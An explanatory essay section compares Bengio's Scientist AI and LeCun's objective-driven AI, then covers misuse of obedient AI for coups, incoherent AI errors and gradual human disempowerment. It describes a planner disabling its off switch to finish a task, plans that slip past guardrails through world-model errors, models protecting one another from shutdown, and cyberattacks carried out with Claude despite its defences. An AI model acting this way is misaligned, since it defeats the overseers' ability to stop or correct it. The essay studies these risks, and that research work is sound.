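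## Systems without goals of their own, and dangers that need no conflicting goal

Yampolskiy's narrow tools would be safer because they could do less. Yoshua Bengio thinks that even a very capable general system could be safe if it had no goals of its own. LawZero, a non-profit where he is scientific director, is trying to build one. LeCun would keep the goals but have engineers write them, along with limits that the system can't break. Bengio's or LeCun's design, if it worked, would allow superhuman AI without a hidden goal that conflicts with people's interests. People could still misuse an obedient system, depend on it too much or suffer from its mistakes.

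### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe an agent as a system with intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals. They argue that AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should remove most of that risk. They define a goal as a preference for one outcome over another. For example, a chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a weather model can forecast rain without preferring it.

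In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how their proposed Scientist AI would work. It would estimate what is true and do nothing else.

1. Software relabels the training data. The sentence "the Earth is flat" becomes "this author wrote that the Earth is flat", which is true even though the Earth is round. Only such things as measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as facts.
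2. Training rewards the predictor for explaining the data. To explain why somebody wrote that the Earth is flat, it has to estimate how likely the Earth is to be flat, and also consider other explanations, such as the author's belonging to a group with false beliefs.
3. Users ask about facts. The two kinds of statement look different in the data, so a user can ask whether the Earth is flat instead of what a person would say about it.
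4. Separate code checks each answer before releasing it. It asks the predictor how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high.

The predictor should average over all the theories that fit the data, giving simpler ones more weight. Suppose two theories about a new chemical are equally simple and fit the data equally well. One gives a 90% chance that releasing it would poison a river, and the other gives no chance. A system that settles on a single theory might report no danger, while the Scientist AI should report 45%, which is enough to stop the release.

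Training must also ignore the effects of predictions on the world. A published forecast that a bank will fail can come true by frightening customers into withdrawing their money. Developers who kept whichever predictor proved most accurate after release could end up selecting for such forecasts. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training on a fixed set of data and don't allow the results of using one predictor to decide which later ones to keep. A company might find the second rule hard to follow, since it would naturally drop a version that its customers disliked.

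### The proof and its limits

The 2026 paper proves a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. In simplified notation, it is

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If a huge number of randomly initialised predictors were sorted by how well they score on the training objective, R would be the largest share of dangerous ones at any score level, and C the most by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a trillion and C is 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion. If C is instead a trillion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

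Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider would require a predictor to underestimate harm across many questions in a coordinated way. Bengio illustrated this with the game of Go in a talk in Montreal, according to an attendee's notes, *World Modeling Workshop 2026* (2026). If a random move has a 1% chance of being right and winning takes 100 right moves, a player moving at random would win one game in 10²⁰⁰.

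But good weather forecasters are also extremely rare among random networks, and training finds them anyway because it rewards good forecasts. The argument therefore depends mostly on C, the assumption that dangerous predictors gain little or nothing in training over safe ones that score equally well. The paper gives reasons to expect this, mainly that training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world, but the theorem assumes it.

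The proof doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors interacting. The paper also doesn't supply a finished method for relabelling the data. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as one layer of a wider system that also needs independent checks and operational controls. Bengio told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that the maths probably won't apply to the first rough versions, because they won't meet all its conditions.

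*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises a different difficulty, which is that a system can't learn what causes what just by observing. Ice-cream sales and drownings rise together, but banning ice cream wouldn't prevent drownings. To find that out, a learner has to intervene in the world or start with assumptions about causes. People can reduce this difficulty by running experiments that the Scientist AI suggests and adding the results to its data. It would still learn more slowly than an agent that could run its own experiments, which would give a laboratory in a hurry a reason to prefer the agent.

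### Turning a predictor into an agent

A predictor with no goals can still answer questions about how to reach one. Suppose someone writes a short program that asks the Scientist AI how likely a robot is to deliver all 100 cups of coffee after each possible action, then carries out the action most likely to succeed. If the robot's off switch works and there is a 5% chance of shutdown before each cup, the correct answer is 0.6%, compared with 100% if the switch is disabled. The program therefore disables the switch, even though the predictor has no preference about coffee and its answers are accurate.

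Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could build such a loop, on purpose or by accident. They propose having the Scientist AI check the actions too. It could estimate the chance that an action would leave people unable to stop the robot, and block the action if that chance was too high. This would work in the coffee example if whoever writes the program includes the check.

Bengio now wants to build agents of this kind. He told 80,000 Hours that he had put too much emphasis on systems without agency, because "what the world is demanding and building are these agents that have goals". In his plan, one network would estimate both whether an action achieves the user's goal and whether it causes harm. Its developers would train it not to push hard towards a goal when its estimates of harm are unreliable. He believes the same mathematics can provide guarantees for these agents,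 but the 2026 proof covers only the predictor.

Companies have a reason to want agents, because human approval is slow. If a system proposes 1,000 steps a day and a person spends one minute approving each, the approvals take almost 17 hours. A company can hire more people to approve the steps, or it can let the software carry them out without approval and work faster than its rivals. Bengio thinks this kind of competition explains why companies and countries take risks they would otherwise avoid.

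Bengio expects most companies to adopt a safer method if it leaves their systems equally capable at a reasonable cost. The cost is uncertain. The 2025 paper says that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, which could roughly double the computing needed for training. In the later interview, he said that a guardrail could use less computing because it only has to predict harm. A full agent would need about as much computing as the leading models. LawZero can't afford that, so he has to persuade a government, a company or a donor with smaller demonstrations.

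### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun's design is an agent from the start and relies on a world model of the kind that AMI Labs is building. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses how a machine can plan with such a model.

1. It estimates the present state of the world from its sensors.
2. It imagines a sequence of actions and uses the world model to predict where they lead.
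3. A *cost* measures how far the predicted result is from the objective that people have set.
4. Guardrails rule out sequences that lead to forbidden states, such as an injured person.
5. The system searches for the sequence with the lowest cost and carries it out.

*Objective-Driven AI*, notes on a 2023 lecture by LeCun, explains that the search takes place while the system is in use, not during training. Language models' goals, by contrast, emerge from training, if they have any. LeCun (2024) calls those models uncontrollable. In his slides he argues that if each piece of text has a chance e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n pieces stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With a 0.1% chance and 1,000 pieces, that is 37%. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that a model can't recover from one, so it underestimates the accuracy of models that correct themselves.

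An engineer could inspect the objective of LeCun's system, and an unbreakable guardrail would be better than the penalties in the coffee example because no number of cups could outweigh it. But the planner can only check plans against the guardrail using the world model's predictions. Suppose it considers 10,000 plans that would disable the switch. The world model predicts the number of cups correctly, but for 0.1% of these plans it fails to predict that the switch will stop working. Ten bad plans then pass the guardrail, each with a predicted 100 cups instead of 18.9. The planner chooses one of them because it selects for the most predicted cups.

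Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun expects such systems to be "safe by construction" and compares the risk to that of flying. The comparison suits parts that fail at random, but an AI system could search through thousands of plans and pick the one its safety tests are most wrong about. A speaker at the Montreal workshop described a similar problem with training a robot inside a learned world model. When the robot earned separate rewards for picking up, lifting and placing an object, it got stuck at the picking stage.

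LeCun's world models also leave out details on purpose, since nobody can predict every pixel of a video. He wants several levels of detail, with the longest plans made at the least detailed levels. A year-long plan for a factory might track output and costs but not whether somebody is standing near a machine. A guardrail at that level can't protect that person, so the system would also need guardrails at the levels that control individual movements, and the levels would have to work together.

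It is also unclear who could change the guardrails. In *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017), parts of the objective are "hardwired and immutable" and other parts are trainable. A later version of the design has a *configurator*, which adjusts the other components, including the cost, to suit the task. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence* objects that LeCun doesn't specify the guardrails or how the configurator would learn to adjust them. The guardrails aren't unbreakable if the configurator can weaken them, but if nobody can change them, people can't correct a guardrail that turns out to be wrong. In 2019, LeCun thought it essential that people could change a machine's objectives.

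### The exchange of February 2026

Bengio and LeCun spoke at the Montreal workshop, and that month they disagreed about whether AI could work without goals. LeCun said that everything useful has an objective, and that language models are unsafe because they imitate people. Bengio answered that he was trying to get rid of hidden, uncontrolled goals.

LeCun and Bengio were using "objective" in two senses. The Scientist AI has a training objective, to explain its data, but it isn't supposed to prefer any outcome in the world. LeCun is right that someone must supply a goal before such a system can do most jobs. Bengio accepts this in his plan for agents, in which the user would provide the goal and the predictor would estimate how to reach it.

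The two designs have therefore become quite similar. Each combines an explicit goal and a check for harm with a model that predicts what will happen. The men also agree that imitation is a problem. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that imitation probably explains why models protect one another from shutdown, as they did in Potter's experiments.

Both designs count against the view that superhuman AI must have dangerous goals, but neither supports the view that such goals appear only when somebody puts them there. Bengio and LeCun are changing how developers build AI because they think the usual method produces bad behaviour that nobody asked for. Their designs are worth researching, but nobody has shown that either works at a superhuman level.

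### People who use obedient systems to gain power

Even if one of these designs succeeds and AI systems do exactly what their owners ask, an owner could still ask for help taking over a country.

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom could refuse or warn others. Obedient machines could replace most of these people, even if the machines don't seek power themselves. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each independently has a 1% chance of exposing it. The plot then has a 0.004% chance of staying secret. If machines can do all but 20 of the jobs, that chance rises to 82%.

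Bengio fears that a small group could use AI to watch people, shape their opinions, find and kill opponents, and build weapons that no other country could resist. He told 80,000 Hours that a lasting dictatorship of this kind is probably more likely than losing control of AI, partly because he now sees a way, through his own research, to prevent unintended loss of control. The Scientist AI would not by itself prevent a dictatorship. Bengio and colleagues point out that people could use its knowledge to design biological weapons or write propaganda aimed at particular groups of voters.

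The evidence so far concerns smaller crimes. According to *World Modeling Workshop 2026*, Bengio cited 30 cyberattacks in his Montreal talk that people had carried out with Claude despite Anthropic's defences. These attacks show that people can direct a commercial model to do serious harm, but not that a small group could take over a government and keep it.

The main reason for doubt is that the group's opponents would have AI too. Digital Watch reports that LeCun favours publishing AI models openly, partly to keep a few companies from gaining too much power. If police forces, newspapers and rival states all had similar systems, perhaps no group would get far enough ahead of the others. But open publication helps less against people who already command an army or most of the computers, and it gives criminals copies that nobody can recall. Bengio prefers a treaty under which countries would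 build advanced AI safely, share the benefits and not use it to dominate others.

Whether an off switch helps depends on who controls it. A court could order a cloud company to cut off a criminal gang, and the company could do so at once. But if people plotting a coup run the company or the government, they control the switch. They could also correct a system that never resists correction to suit their plans. The system would be safer if it also refused to help with a coup, and Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to refuse work it finds wrong, but the plotters might retrain the system.

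Even if machines have no urge to dominate, as LeCun and Zador argue, they can still be dangerous when used by people who do. It is fair to blame those people rather than the AI, as with any weapon, but that doesn't reduce the danger.

### Serious errors without a consistent aim

A system can also do harm without following anybody's plan, its own included. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), a study from Anthropic, divides a model's errors into two parts:

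Error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is a tendency to make the same mistake every time, and *variance* is how much the answers differ from one another. The study calls the share of error due to variance *error-incoherence*. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg and three systems prescribe it repeatedly.

| Doses prescribed | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 mg | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
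| 90 or 110 mg, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 100 or 120 mg, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

The first system behaves as though it were aiming at the wrong dose, while the second is equally inaccurate without aiming at anything wrong. *The Hot Mess of AI* compares the first kind of failure to pursuing a wrong goal and the second to an industrial accident. It tests whether more intelligent systems become less coherent, and in one artificial environment variance came to dominate as models grew larger. If superhuman systems fail in the same way, Russell's determined planner describes them poorly, and people should worry more about accidents.

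The measure has a serious limitation. It describes errors on the task, and the coffee robot that disables its switch and delivers all 100 cups makes no error on its task. A high share of variance also doesn't show whether bias is large or small. If total error falls from 200 to 50 while the share due to variance rises from 50% to 80%, bias² falls from 100 to 10. Whether the remaining 10 matters depends on what the system is doing. A system also has to be fairly coherent to outperform the best humans at work that takes months, so the most capable systems may be those in which developers have reduced the variance.

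Random errors are also less likely than shared ones to add up to a global catastrophe. If 1,000 copies of a model each have an independent 1% chance of making a bad mistake, about ten will make it. If they share a bias, all 1,000 may make it on the same day. People can often reduce random errors by asking several times and taking the majority answer. If a system is wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority of three answers will be wrong in only 2.8% of cases. But asking again can't undo an action that has already destroyed a power station, and a single error could be catastrophic if the system controlled weapons.

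An off switch is most useful against a system with no consistent aim, because such a system won't plan to defeat it. The switch must work quickly and without the system's cooperation, since a confused system may answer a request to stop with gibberish, as DeepSeek's model sometimes did in *ShutdownMod*. Cutting the power or canceling the agent's access avoids this problem. Neither can undo harm that happens before anyone notices, and an error in a medical dose may take less than a second.

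### The gradual loss of human influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence little by little as economies, governments and cultural institutions come to rely on AI instead of on them. This could happen without a plot or a dramatic failure.

Institutions look after people partly because they need them. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike would quickly leave it short of money, so it has a strong reason to listen to workers. If AI does most of the work and taxes on wages fall to 10% of revenue, a strike costs the government much less. People may keep the right to vote, but governments have one less reason to respect it. Soldiers, whose willingness to fight has limited what rulers could do, could lose leverage in the same way.

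*Gradual Disempowerment* quotes Critch and Russell's account of how competition could drive this change. Firms automate their internal decisions to work faster, then prefer to deal with other automated firms because they respond faster too. A firm that keeps people in charge loses business even if its decisions are better. The researcher Paul Christiano adds that machine learning helps institutions get what they can measure. A school system might use AI to raise test scores while its pupils learn less, and the scores would make the policy look like a success.

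The evidence for the whole process is thin, since it would take decades and has barely begun. States funded by oil offer a partial precedent. Political scientists have long argued that a government is less answerable to its citizens when it doesn't need their taxes, though they dispute the size of the effect. There are also early signs of people handing oversight to AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said that Anthropic had chosen its model Mythos to monitor Mythos because it did the job better than the other models the company had tried. A company can have good reasons for each decision like this and still end up with fewer people who understand what its systems are doing.

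*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one by Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. That assumption is questionable if AI is also weakening the economy and the state, because AI companies need chips, electricity, investors and working courts. A society in decline might become unable to supply them, and AI's advance would stall. The objection is much weaker if the economy keeps growing but needs people less.

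A more basic objection is that people would still own the companies and elect the governments, and could change course when they saw what was happening. People have often regulated industries richer and better organised than themselves. But each voter or shareholder may see only a series of reasonable improvements, and those who profit most from AI would have the most money to oppose a change. How reassuring this objection is depends on whether people act while institutions still need them.

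Any machine in this scenario could be switched off, since none of them resists, but switching one off wouldn't solve the problem, because no single machine is at fault. If one bank switches off its lending system, its customers go to another bank, and if every bank switches its system off at once, businesses can't borrow. A rule for all banks, such as requiring a person to approve every large loan, would do more good, because no bank would lose customers to a domestic rival by following it.
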